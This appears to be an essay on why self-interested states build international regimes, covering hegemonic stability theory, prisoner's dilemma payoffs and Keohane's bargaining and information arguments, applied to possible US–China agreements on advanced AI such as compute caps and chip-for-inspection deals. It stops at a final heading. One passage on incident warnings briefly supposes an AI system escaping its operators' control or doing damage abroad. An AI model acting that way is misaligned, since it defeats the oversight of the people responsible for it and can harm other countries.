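# Why Self-Interested States Build International Regimes, and What This Implies for Agreements on Advanced AI

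## What an international regime is and why self-interested states might want one

An international regime is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states expect one another to follow in one area of policy, such as trade, money or the spread of nuclear weapons. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) credits John Ruggie with introducing the term to the study of world politics in 1975. Regime theorists ask why self-interested states with no higher authority over them accept common rules, and what makes those rules last. The question now has practical importance for advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable of the day. In 2026 the United States and China opened a dialogue and agreed on a channel for incidents, but neither accepted any limit on development.

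States have registered about 30,000 treaties since 1946, by the count in the United Nations' *Treaty Series 3002* (2021), even though no authority above them can enforce their promises. In this literature, "anarchy" means the absence of such an authority, not disorder. A firm can go to court when a supplier breaks a contract, but a government whose partner breaks a treaty has to rely on its own means and on whatever help other governments choose to give. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General*, which leaves out agreements between two states, has 704 entries, including amendments. These counts don't show how many promises were kept, but governments put a great deal of work into negotiating treaties, which would be hard to explain if they expected nothing to come of them.

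The rules also have gaps, which a good theory has to explain. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asked "why does cooperation emerge in some cases and not in others?" One set of theories attributes cooperation to a dominant state that supplies the rules. Another, which Keohane developed, attributes it to what states gain from having them.

### The four parts of a regime

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner 1982) gives the usual definition of an international regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area. For Krasner, principles are beliefs about facts, causes or what is right. Norms are general standards of conduct that give states rights and obligations. Rules are more specific instructions to do or not do something, and decision-making procedures are the practices by which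 members make and carry out collective choices.

The postwar trade regime shows how these parts fit together. It grew up around the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. Its main principle, in Keohane's account, was that open and nondiscriminatory exchange is valuable. From this followed the norms that members should not discriminate among one another, should reciprocate concessions, and should move toward freer trade over time, though they did not have to open their borders at once. The rules were more exact. For example, they set a ceiling on the tariff for a given product and let richer countries favour goods from poorer ones. The procedures included long rounds of negotiation in which members exchanged tariff cuts.

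Krasner thought that principles and norms give a regime its identity, so members can rewrite the rules without ending it. The distinction can be hard to apply. The provision for poorer countries broke the norm of equal treatment, but the industrial states called it a temporary exception. At American insistence, GATT members added the idea of "graduation", under which countries would accept the ordinary rules as they developed. Speakers for the developing world saw the provision as a step toward a different regime, based on redistribution and equity. The provision's wording isn't enough to determine who was right, because that depends on what governments thought they were doing.

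A breach can be evidence that a norm still has force. States bug embassies and give their spies diplomatic cover, but they hide it. Krasner took this secrecy as a sign that the norm protecting foreign envoys had weakened but not collapsed. By contrast, the groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval challenged the norm openly.

Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, found the four parts hard to tell apart because principles shade into norms, and norms into rules. They also noted that a norm can be so broad that no state ever abandons it. Their example was "embedded liberalism", Ruggie's name for the postwar compromise between open markets and social stability at home. Every government strikes some balance between the two, so an observer looking for this norm will always conclude that the regime is intact. Haggard and Simmons set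 out a narrower definition that counts only explicit agreements among several states. Keohane focused on mid-level injunctions, those important enough to affect behaviour and specific enough that violations can be identified. That seems the most usable test, and it is a demanding one for AI. A shared belief that powerful systems are dangerous would be a principle, but by this test there would be no regime until governments could identify some act as a breach.

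Susan Strange had a more basic doubt, which Krasner reports at length. She held that the arrangements people call regimes give way as soon as bargaining power or perceived interests shift, so the word only hides the power relations that produce the outcomes. Much of this dispute is about timing, because if rules change as soon as power does, they explain nothing by themselves.

### Agreements, treaties, organisations and the meaning of "binding"

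An agreement is a particular bargain, often made once and for one purpose. A regime is the framework that makes such bargains easier to reach. *The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane 1982) gives the example of the United States, Japan and the European Community agreeing to reduce a particular tariff. GATT's norms and procedures already covered what counts as a fair exchange and who else should benefit, so they did not have to settle those questions from scratch. States can also cooperate without a regime. Haggard and Simmons mention the package of measures that the advanced industrial states adopted at their Bonn summit in 1978. Restraint in a limited war may not amount to a regime either. Robert Jervis, whom Krasner follows here, argued that the belligerents in Korea spared each other's sanctuaries only as long as it served their short-term interests.

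An organisation, unlike a regime, is a body with staff, offices and a budget. Most regimes have at least a small organisation to settle disputes or collect information, but some rules need very little administration. A ban on nuclear tests, for example, mainly requires states to refrain from testing.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty in Article 2 as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever it is called. A joint statement that creates no legal duties is therefore an agreement but not a treaty. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

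Without an enforcer, "binding" in this legal sense means that the other parties may hold a breach against the offender as a wrong. Whether the promise also binds in practice depends on what a state would lose by breaking it. Andrew Guzman's book *How International Law Works* (2008), as Thompson summarises it, gives purely selfish states three reasons to comply. Other states may stop complying in turn (reciprocity), punish the offender (retaliation), or avoid it as a partner in future (reputation). None of these requires a treaty, since a government that breaks an informal understanding can lose partners too. Legal form probably helps a little, by making the promise more exact and the breach harder to deny. But all three depend on somebody noticing the breach, and they do little to deter a state that expects to cheat unseen or to gain so much that later punishment no longer matters.

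### What rational-choice analysis assumes

Keohane borrows from the economics of the firm. Governments generally respond to incentives. Like buyers in a market, they weigh what they would gain and lose by joining a regime, staying in it or leaving, and they can always refuse.

Keohane can assume that states join regimes voluntarily, even in a world of armies and sanctions, because he separates the choice from the constraints on it, which powerful states partly set. During the Second World War and just after it, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own grip on Middle Eastern oil. Both steps made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for postwar trade and money. Britain still chose to go along, and one can ask what it gained, but the United States had already made its alternatives worse. So a regime that every member joined voluntarily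 may be quite unfair to some of them. It may also be designed to harm outsiders, as a cartel is.

Keohane uses the method to explain tendencies in how regimes form, grow and decay, and does not expect it to account for the decisions of particular governments. An analyst could use it to argue that some change in costs or information makes an agreement on AI more likely, but it would be a mistake to use it to forecast the result of a particular summit.

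The approach leaves out domestic politics, which Haggard and Simmons considered its most serious omission, and takes governments' ideas about their own interests as given. It also sets aside the possibility that officials follow a norm because they believe in it, although Keohane thought this likely to matter in many real cases.

### Why states that would gain from restraint still race

Coordination between states has many of the features of a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. Each state is therefore tempted to let the others pay, which economists call free riding. Suppose ten states face a common danger, and each can spend 3 on reducing it, which brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. Each contribution is worth 10 to the group but only 1 to the state that pays for it. If all ten pay, each gains 10 − 3 = 7, but a state that holds back while the other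 nine pay gains 9. If all ten follow this reasoning and hold back, each gets nothing. A very large state might capture enough of the benefit to pay alone, and hegemonic stability theory builds on that exception. Not everything a regime provides is a public good, since members can, for instance, deny their tariff cuts to outsiders.

Between two states, the same trap is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the dilemma to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran in 1950. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom gains by confessing, though both would be better off if both stayed silent.

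Now suppose the prisoners are two rival states, A and B, that have promised to hold back from some dangerous activity. Each must decide whether to comply or race without knowing what the other will do. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | B complies | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A complies** | C, C (3, 3) | S, T (1, 4) |
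| **A races** | T, S (4, 1) | R, R (2, 2) |

T is the payoff for cheating on a rival that complies, C the payoff when both comply, R the payoff when both race, and S the payoff for complying while the rival cheats. (Most textbooks write R for the reward of mutual cooperation and P for the punishment of mutual defection, so their letters do not match these.)

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by complying and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so it races too. Each ends up with 2 when both could have had 3, and neither can fix this alone, because a state that switches to compliance while its rival races drops from 2 to 1.

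Any payoffs in the order T > C > R > S give the same result. Nor does the result require malice, since a government may race because it hopes for a payoff of 4 or because it fears a payoff of 1, and the two motives look the same from outside.

Signing a promise does not help unless something also changes what a state gains or loses by cheating, or what each side can find out about the other. Keohane illustrates this with two prisoners who belong to the Mafia. A member who confesses can expect to be murdered, so silence is the better choice for both, whatever the prosecutor offers. States have no such organisation above them, but they expect to deal with each other again, so the punishment that follows a betrayal can outweigh the gain from it.

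The basic reason a selfish state might want a regime is that it would like the 3 and cannot get it by acting alone. In Keohane's theory, regimes help chiefly by making bargains easier to strike and improving information. The collapse of talks does not prove that the two sides' interests were incompatible. Keohane remarks that if we could infer interests from outcomes in this way, the First World War would have been in the interests of the Austrian, German and Russian empires, none of which survived it. Krasner notes that regimes cannot help states that care only about the gap between themselves and a rival, and that there are few regimes in security, where states come closer to this condition than in most economic matters.

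An agreement on advanced AI could cover several things, some much harder than others. The easiest would be incident warnings, in which each government alerts the other when a system escapes its operators' control or does damage abroad, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. Governments could go further by adopting common methods for testing whether a system can, say, break into protected networks, and perhaps by reviewing the results together. They could also limit training, either by capping the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that a developer may use for one system or by halting work beyond some level of capability. Under an agreement on chips, a state might get access to advanced processors in return for accepting inspections or restrictions on their use. The payoffs in the table fit limits on training best, because a state that secretly carries on while its rival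 stops may gain a large lead. A state that sends a warning risks much less, perhaps some embarrassment and a hint about what its systems can do. Chips differ in another way, since an exporter can withhold them from a state that breaks its word, but that state would still benefit from the safety that other states' restraint provides.

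## Hegemonic stability theory: order supplied by a dominant state

Hegemonic stability theory starts from an exception to free riding: a state can be so large that it gains from providing a public good even if no other state contributes. According to the theory, strong regimes arise when one state, the hegemon, has far more of the relevant resources than any other, and they decay as its lead shrinks.

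Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, a history of the debate, traces the name "hegemonic stability theory" to Keohane, who used it in 1980 without accepting the theory. The idea came from the economist Charles Kindleberger in 1973, and two political scientists, Robert Gilpin and Krasner, soon developed it. All three wrote within a few years of the collapse of Bretton Woods, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates. Many observers thought the collapse marked the beginning of the end of American dominance, and the three expected the world economy to become less open as that dominance declined.

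### From public goods to a single provider

Kindleberger's premise was that a stable world economy is a public good. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain that small and medium-sized countries will leave it to others to provide, so the task falls to a hegemon. The theory borrows from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which uses the term "privileged group" for one in which some member gains enough from a public good to provide it alone. It would follow that regimes are strong when one state holds most of the power and weak when several share it.

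Suppose a regime costs 60 to run and gives three states, X, Y and Z, benefits worth 100 in total. If X receives 70, it gains 10 by paying the full cost. If the shares are 40, 30 and 30, no state will pay alone, since even X would lose 20. The table gives each state's net gain, including a case in which X and Y split the cost.

| Shares of the benefit and who pays | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
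| 70, 15, 15; X pays 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 40, 30, 30; X pays 60 | −20 | 30 | 30 |
| 40, 30, 30; X pays 35 and Y pays 25 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

X's decision depends on the cost and the total benefit as well as on its share. If the cost fell to 35, a state with a share of 40 would pay alone, even though the distribution of power had not changed. The argument also assumes that the most powerful state benefits most. That is plausible for a financial system centred on London or New York, but less so for a danger that threatens every country alike.

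A hegemon is also less necessary where members can exclude states that do not contribute. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, for instance, governments agreed on codes for non-tariff barriers (obstacles to imports other than duties), and only those that signed could claim the benefits.

### Leaders that pay and leaders that coerce

In *The World in Depression*, Kindleberger argued that the slump of 1929 became so deep and long because no country took responsibility for the international economic system. Britain had done so before the First World War but no longer could, and the United States was able but unwilling. He thought the world economy needed "one stabilizer", a country that would keep its market open to other countries' goods, keep long-term loans flowing abroad when business was slack, and supply short-term money in a crisis. This is expensive, and other countries may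 contribute nothing, but Kindleberger, who had worked on the proposal that became the Marshall Plan, thought a leader had to accept the expense.

Supplying a regime may weaken the hegemon, because smaller states gain relatively more from it than the hegemon does. According to *The lack of a Big Bully* (van Ham, 1992), the theory treats this imbalance as a major cause of the hegemon's decline. In the first row of the table, X nets 10 after contributing 60, while Y and Z each gain 15 and contribute nothing.

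Gilpin and Krasner emphasise the leading state's self-interest. Gilpin argues that the most powerful members of any society create its structure to advance their own interests, and that rising powers try to change it as long as they gain more than they lose by doing so. A self-interested leader may force markets open for its own security, or threaten to cut off trade and investment unless others help pay for the order.

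*State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner, 1976) explains why a large, advanced country can credibly threaten to close its market. Small countries depend heavily on trade, and poor ones find it hard to move workers between industries, so both suffer badly if trade stops, while the large, advanced country loses much less. It can also offer access to its market as a reward, or undercut a stubborn state's exporters in other countries. Krasner considered military force an inefficient way to change economic policy, and unlikely except against much weaker states.

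In the example, coercion changes who gains. If X, with its share of 70, pays the 60 and then makes Y and Z hand over 10 each, X nets 30 and they keep 5 each. If it takes 20 from each, it nets 50 and they lose 5 each, so they would be better off with no regime. Even a state with a share of 40 could profit from running the regime if it could extract more than 20 from the others. So the coercive version requires a powerful state, but not one that gets most of the benefit, and it can produce a strong regime that most members don't want. Webb and Krasner add that in this version states need not start with a shared interest in the regime, since some may resist an arrangement that makes them richer if it strengthens a rival more.

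### Whether a small group can replace the hegemon

Keohane objected that the logic of collective action does not limit leadership to a single state. Duncan Snidal extended the criticism in 1985 and called the theory "a special case", because states can also supply public goods by acting together. Olson had already described an "intermediate group", in which no member gains enough to provide the good alone but each can see the effect of its own refusal to contribute. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar "k-group", whose members each contribute on condition that the others do.

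The last row of the table is such a case. X and Y receive 70 between them, more than the cost of 60, so both can gain. If either withdraws, the regime fails and both get nothing, which gives each a reason to keep paying. But Z gains the most, because it receives 30 and pays nothing, and Y would like to be in Z's place. Y may refuse to contribute in the hope that X will ask Z for the money, while Z may be waiting for X to ask Y. X and Y also have to agree on how to divide the cost, and they could disagree because any payment by X between 30 and 40 leaves both with a gain.

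Snidal's objection therefore weakens the claim that a regime needs a hegemon, but it does not show that a small group will succeed. Success depends on whether some group of states, of any size, gains more from the regime than it must contribute and can agree on who contributes. As the group grows, a member's refusal to contribute becomes harder to notice and agreement becomes harder to reach.

### Tests on trade and money

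Krasner's study was the most systematic of the early tests. It covered the 1820s to the 1970s and measured the openness of world trade by tariff levels, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far advanced states concentrated their trade on particular less developed regions. It measured power by comparing countries' income per person, total output, and shares of world trade and investment. If the theory is right, trade should open while a hegemon is rising and close as it declines.

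The theory fit three of Krasner's six periods. From 1820 to 1879 Britain was rising, and tariffs fell across much of Europe, especially after Britain signed a trade treaty with France in 1860. From 1880 to 1900 Britain was in relative decline, and Germany, France, Italy and Russia raised their tariffs. From 1945 to 1960 the United States was dominant, and tariffs fell again. Krasner conceded that the theory did not fully explain 1900 to 1913, 1919 to 1939, or the years after 1960, largely because policies changed well after power had shifted.

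Fitting three of six periods is modest support for the theory when history offers only two hegemons, and even those three periods include evidence that doesn't fit well. Tariffs rose in the late 1870s because new railways had brought cheap grain from the American Midwest within reach of Europe, so British decline was at most part of the cause. For the postwar period, Krasner had regional trade figures for four pairs of partners, including France and French West Africa. All four pairs traded more exclusively with each other in 1954, at the height of American power, than in 1938, although the theory predicts the reverse.

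Britain is a doubtful hegemon in any case. The table uses Krasner's figures to compare Britain at its peak with the United States around 1960. A value above 1 means that the country was ahead of every other. (The investment figures are not quite comparable, since Britain's measures accumulated holdings and the American one measures flows.)

| Ratio to the largest other country | Britain, 1880 | United States, about 1960 |
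| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per person | 1.30 | 2.05 |
| Total output | 0.79 | 2.81 |
| Share of world trade | 2.22 | 2.15 |
| Share of world investment | 1.93 | 6.60 |

Britain led in trade and finance, but the American economy was already larger by 1860. Britain could not entice or compel the United States to give up its high tariffs, or stop Germany from raising its own in 1879. Britain still counts as a hegemon if only trade and finance matter, but an analyst then needs a way to choose the relevant resource before knowing the outcome. If Britain was not a hegemon, Europe opened its markets without one, and the United States after 1945 is the only clear case left.

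The evidence from monetary history is also mixed. Barry Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1989) compares the classical gold standard, the interwar system and Bretton Woods to see whether a dominant economy explains how each began, operated and collapsed. The theory helps explain the smooth running of the gold standard and early Bretton Woods, and some of the interwar troubles, but much of the other evidence is hard to reconcile with it. Cohen interprets the study as showing that a hegemon is not enough to sustain a monetary order and is sometimes unnecessary.

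Krasner returned to the question in 1989 with Michael Webb, when there were about fifteen years of new data. The early theorists had predicted that American decline would bring instability and closed markets. The United States had declined until about 1970. Its share of output in the OECD, a group of mostly industrial countries, fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970, and its share of world monetary reserves fell from 50 per cent in 1950 to about 16 per cent. Then the decline largely stopped, and in 1986 its share of OECD output was still about 40 per cent. Meanwhile markets kept opening. West Germany's trade grew from 40 per cent of its output in 1970 to nearly 58 per cent in 1987, and net international bank credit grew from $122 billion in 1972 to $1,485 billion in 1985. Non-tariff barriers may have increased, but Webb and Krasner found no figures that allowed a comparison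 with the 1950s and 1960s.

They concluded that if stability requires a hegemon, and the United States had ceased to be one, then the facts contradicted the theory. The theory can be defended by saying that the United States was still a hegemon, as Susan Strange had argued in 1987 when she called its lost hegemony a "myth". Keohane later conceded the point. But nobody had stated in advance how large a lead a hegemon needs, so a defender can always move the threshold to fit events. Kindleberger's version holds up somewhat better, since the United States kept its market open in the early 1980s and provided emergency finance for large Third World debtors, as a leader should in a crisis.

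### Nuclear non-proliferation, a regime of two rivals

The trade and monetary regimes were among American allies. The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are harder for hegemonic stability theory to explain, because the United States built them with its main enemy, the Soviet Union, and neither could have imposed them on the other. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the following year.

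The early history looks more like the work of a hegemon. Smith (1987), in *Explaining the non-proliferation regime*, notes that the United States at first ran the safeguards on nuclear exports itself, through deals with individual countries, and handed them to the International Atomic Energy Agency only after the agency established inspection procedures in 1960. In 1956 and again in 1965, France tried to buy Canadian uranium without restrictions on its use. The United States objected both times, and both sales fell through. In 1965 it also blocked the sale of computers that could have helped the French weapons programme. But France had uranium at home and in its former colonies, and it had tested a bomb in 1960. Coercion by even the leading supplier therefore made it harder for France to build a bomb but did not prevent it.

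Smith concluded that neither hegemony nor self-interest could account for the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and that theorists should pay more attention to knowledge and learning. That conclusion seems hasty for the two superpowers. Both had much to lose from additional nuclear states, and each had leverage over its own allies, so the two together could find the effort worthwhile even if neither would have managed alone. Webb and Krasner mention David Lake's argument that cooperation is possible with two dominant actors. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why so many states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and Smith's appeal to learning is more persuasive there.

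The case shows that rivals can supply order jointly, but it is only a partial model for AI because the treaty mainly restricted other countries, which is easier for two rivals to agree on than limits on themselves. The two sponsors kept their arsenals and promised only to negotiate in good faith about reducing them.

### Whether AI has a hegemon

If the relevant resource is computing hardware, the United States has a strong claim to be the dominant state. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings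 could use, and combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for the Chinese site in early 2028, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A comparison of two sites could mislead, but the gap in chip production is even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The United States is therefore more dominant in AI hardware than Britain ever was in commerce, since Britain's share of world trade in 1880 was about twice its nearest rival's.

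The American lead in the models themselves is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the scores of the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The true gap could be larger, since American companies may hold stronger systems that they have not released. It could also grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, because Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips and American companies are making it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

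These gaps affect the two versions of the theory differently. A Kindleberger-style hegemon could pay for safety research, develop tests for dangerous capabilities and give the results to everyone. The United States could afford that, and others would benefit without contributing. But it cannot bring about worldwide restraint by restraining itself. If American companies paused development for three months and Chinese companies kept their pace, Kimi's successors would roughly catch up to where the Americans had stopped.

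The coercive version fits better, because the United States can withhold chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), describes an American rule that since 19 November 2026 has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting access elsewhere in Asia to chips they could not import. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Countries outside the rivalry are therefore bearing some of the losses.

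The same control could serve as an inducement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues against loosening the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Offering China that many chips in return for inspections or limits on training would be coercive supply in Krasner's sense. Denial alone would not be, because it slows China down without giving it a rule to accept or anything to gain by accepting one.

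The leverage may also weaken with use, since China has more reason to replace chips it cannot buy, and the AI company DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many AI chips Huawei can make, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. The United States therefore probably has at least a few years in which it could offer access to chips in exchange for agreement to rules.

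The other reading is that AI has a group of two. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put American data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, China's at over 24, and that of the other regions they cover at about 31. These figures include data centres not used for AI. On these figures, the United States has about half of the total, and the two countries together have about 72 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that each country's benefit from a regime matched its share of capacity. If the regime cost 60, as in the earlier example, the United States would not pay for it alone, but the two countries could pay for it together. They would also avoid one difficulty that X and Y had, because no third country is large enough to take China's place if it refuses.

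Krasner's model predicts that a few very large states at unequal levels of development will tend to keep their markets closed to one another, because openness would leave the less advanced ones more exposed to pressure. China might likewise think that a regime dependent on American chips would expose it to American pressure.

The hegemonic reading seems right for chips, and perhaps for rules that the United States and China would impose on everyone else. It seems wrong for limits on training, because the United States can delay China but has not been able to stop it, and a limit that bound only American companies would soon become pointless. Both states would need to contribute to such limits. Olson's logic indicates when both could gain from contributing, but not how they should divide the burden or how either would know that the other was doing its share.

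## The demand for regimes: lower bargaining costs and better information

Two states capable of sustaining a regime together still have to agree on terms, and each must find out whether the other is complying. Keohane built his theory on difficulties like these. In 1982 he argued that hegemonic stability theory covers only the supply of regimes. It predicts how far states will provide regimes at a given level of demand, but not why governments want regimes or how much they would give up to keep one. It therefore has trouble explaining why regimes outlast shifts in power, why some institutions in one policy area last longer than others, and why regimes were more extensive in the late twentieth century than in the late nineteenth, when Britain supposedly led.

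Supply and demand are only a metaphor here. The governments that want a regime usually have to create it themselves, and a single change can affect both supply and demand. For example, having many connected disputes makes common rules more useful but also harder to negotiate.

### Why governments want rules as well as agreements

Governments must reach an agreement to create a regime, so regimes seem like a roundabout way to get agreements. Governments would not create them if they wanted no agreements, or if they could make any agreement they liked without effort or expense. To explain why governments do create them, Keohane turned to the economics of market failure, which studies why people miss trades that would benefit both sides. Economists in this field attribute the missed trades to the conditions under which people bargain rather than to stupidity.

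The key result comes from a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. Keohane illustrates it with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law lets the laundry claim compensation, the factory will spend the $10,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it, say, $15,000 to stop. The factory then makes $5,000, and the laundry saves $5,000 compared with drying indoors. The soot stops at the lowest cost in both cases, and the law affects only who pays. A state harmed by another is usually in the laundry's position in the second case, because sovereignty tends to leave the victim to bear the harm.

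If this result held between states, they would need no regimes, and any failure to cooperate would mean that their interests really conflicted. But it requires a legal framework that settles who is liable, perfect information, and bargaining without transaction costs. Keohane inverted the theorem to argue that a regime can be useful only if at least one of these conditions fails. In world politics, all three fail all the time.

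Regimes do the least to establish liability, because no court can reliably enforce the bits of law they create. They can still discourage some conduct. A discriminatory trade deal violated GATT's rules, so it justified retaliation and could harm a government's dealings on many other trade questions. Most of Keohane's argument concerns the other two conditions.

Making bargaining easier does not always help. Later critics of Coase showed that with three or more parties, an outsider may be able to offer some members of any coalition a better deal, so if deals took no effort to make, the parties might renegotiate forever. A regime should therefore make bargains that fit its rules easier to reach and other bargains harder.

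### When a regime repays its cost

Keohane expects regimes to develop only where separate agreements would cost more than the same agreements within a regime plus the cost of setting it up. Suppose a separate agreement takes 10 units of effort, an agreement within a regime takes 4, and setting up the regime takes 30. Each agreement made within the regime then saves 6 units. Five agreements take 50 units either way, but six take 60 separately and 54 within the regime, so the regime saves effort from the sixth agreement on. In general, the number of agreements must exceed the set-up effort divided by the saving on each, here 30 ÷ 6 = 5.

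Regimes make agreements easier to negotiate by providing a place to meet, staff who prepare the talks, and rules that negotiators need not reopen each time. The number of bargains depends on what Keohane called issue density, the number of important, interlinked questions in a policy area. Separate agreements hardly affect one another when density is low but interfere when it is high. For example, a country may be unable to cut its industrial tariffs without damage unless others cut their agricultural ones, and its warships' passage through a strait may depend on a wider settlement about territorial waters.

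To see what the links add, suppose each separate agreement costs 1 more for every earlier agreement that negotiators have to reconcile it with. The first costs 10, the second 11, and so on. Within a regime, negotiators check each new agreement against one set of rules, so its cost stays at 4.

| Number of agreements | Separate, no links | Separate, all linked | Within a regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
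| 4 | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 75 | 54 |
| 10 | 100 | 145 | 70 |

With links, the regime is worthwhile from the fifth agreement instead of the sixth, and by the tenth it saves 75 instead of 30. Keohane hypothesized that greater issue density increases the demand for regimes and makes them more extensive. This is hard to test because an analyst must decide where a policy area begins and ends before counting the issues in it. Keohane also conceded that links can raise the cost of creating a regime, as they did in the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s. If the set-up cost in the example rose from 30 to 105, ten linked agreements would no longer justify a regime.

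The calculation also adds up everyone's costs, but some state has to organise the regime. If two states share the savings equally but one bears the whole cost of 30, that state gains only 3 per agreement and needs eleven agreements, not six, to come out ahead. Keohane accepts that the supply of regimes therefore matters too, and that it helps to have a large state that captures much of the benefit.

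Andrew Moravcsik's *A New Statecraft?* questions whether the costs of bargaining are high. It concludes that interventions by senior officials of international organisations are generally redundant or futile, because governments can almost always organise their own negotiations efficiently. In a few cases, officials made a difference by helping to overcome divisions within or across countries. This finding weakens the case for secretariats more than the case for rules, since governments that manage without a mediator may still save effort by starting from an agreed text. But it suggests that when only two capable governments are bargaining, the case for a regime must rest mostly on the information it provides.

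A regime can also make it easier to trade a concession on one subject for one on another. Such trades are hard inside a government because the ministry that loses from a trade will resist it, however much another ministry gains. If a regime groups related subjects, the same ministry often handles both and can weigh the loss against the gain. Dividing the subjects between two regimes may make the trade harder than before.

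### What governments need to know about each other

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane called providing information the most important thing regimes do, at least from the standpoint of market failure. Suppose a government gains 10 from an agreement if its partner complies and loses 30 if the partner cheats. The government should sign only if it thinks compliance is more than 75 per cent likely. At 60 per cent, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so it refuses, even if the partner would have complied. If better information raises its estimate to 80 per cent, the expected result becomes +2 and it signs, although neither side's interests have changed.

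Unequal information often makes agreement difficult. Keohane borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so buyers offer less for every car, and owners of good cars may refuse to sell at that price. A government that means to keep a promise has the same problem as the owner of a good car. Its assurances achieve little, because a government that meant to cheat would offer the same ones.

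A second difficulty is moral hazard, which arises when an agreement encourages the conduct it was meant to guard against. A large bank that expects the central bank to rescue it may make riskier loans. Similarly, states that could count on help after an accident might take fewer precautions.

States also face partners that lie or promise more than they can deliver. An irresponsible government may sign in good faith, assuming that conditions will stay favourable, and later find that it cannot keep its commitments. Eagerness to join is a poor guide to reliability, since the keenest states may be those that expect to receive more than they contribute. Keohane's example is research sharing, where weak states have much to gain and little to give, but the scheme fails without the strong states.

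Regimes can reduce these problems without an enforcer. Rules give governments a common standard for judging one another's records, and a secretariat can supply the same information to everyone. When several issues are linked, a government caught cheating on one may lose cooperation on the rest, so governments have less reason to deceive one another. Linking issues works best when no single issue is large compared with the whole, so it would do little to discourage deception on an issue that could decide the balance of power.

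Keohane adds a norm of generalized commitment, under which members support the regime without calculating whether each act will benefit them, and expect others to do the same when positions are reversed. Without this norm, every package of agreements would have to leave each essential member better off, which is hard to arrange quickly during a currency crisis or a sudden military threat. In *Security regimes*, Jervis (1982) gives the example of the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers of the early nineteenth century restrained themselves, expecting others to reciprocate.

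Keohane argues that a selfish government can have reason to obey a norm that forbids it to weigh its interests case by case. It can weigh them once, for the norm as a whole, and conclude that it gains over the years if everyone follows it. This is plausible when the norm requires a long series of modest sacrifices, but much less so when a single sacrifice could be ruinous, because the government would then have strong reason to weigh its interests again.

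Keohane also argues that open governments make better partners, because foreign officials can learn how strongly a government's ministries support a policy and whether it is likely to last. Leaks help provide this information, though American officials often complained that their government's leaks put them at a disadvantage. In the trade and monetary regimes at their height, officials of different countries knew one another well and sometimes saw each other's supposedly confidential papers. A closed government may be equally sincere but has fewer ways to prove it, so others discount its promises. Openness can also hurt a government, since one that sends many conflicting messages can look unable to carry out any policy.

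### Whether usefulness explains origins

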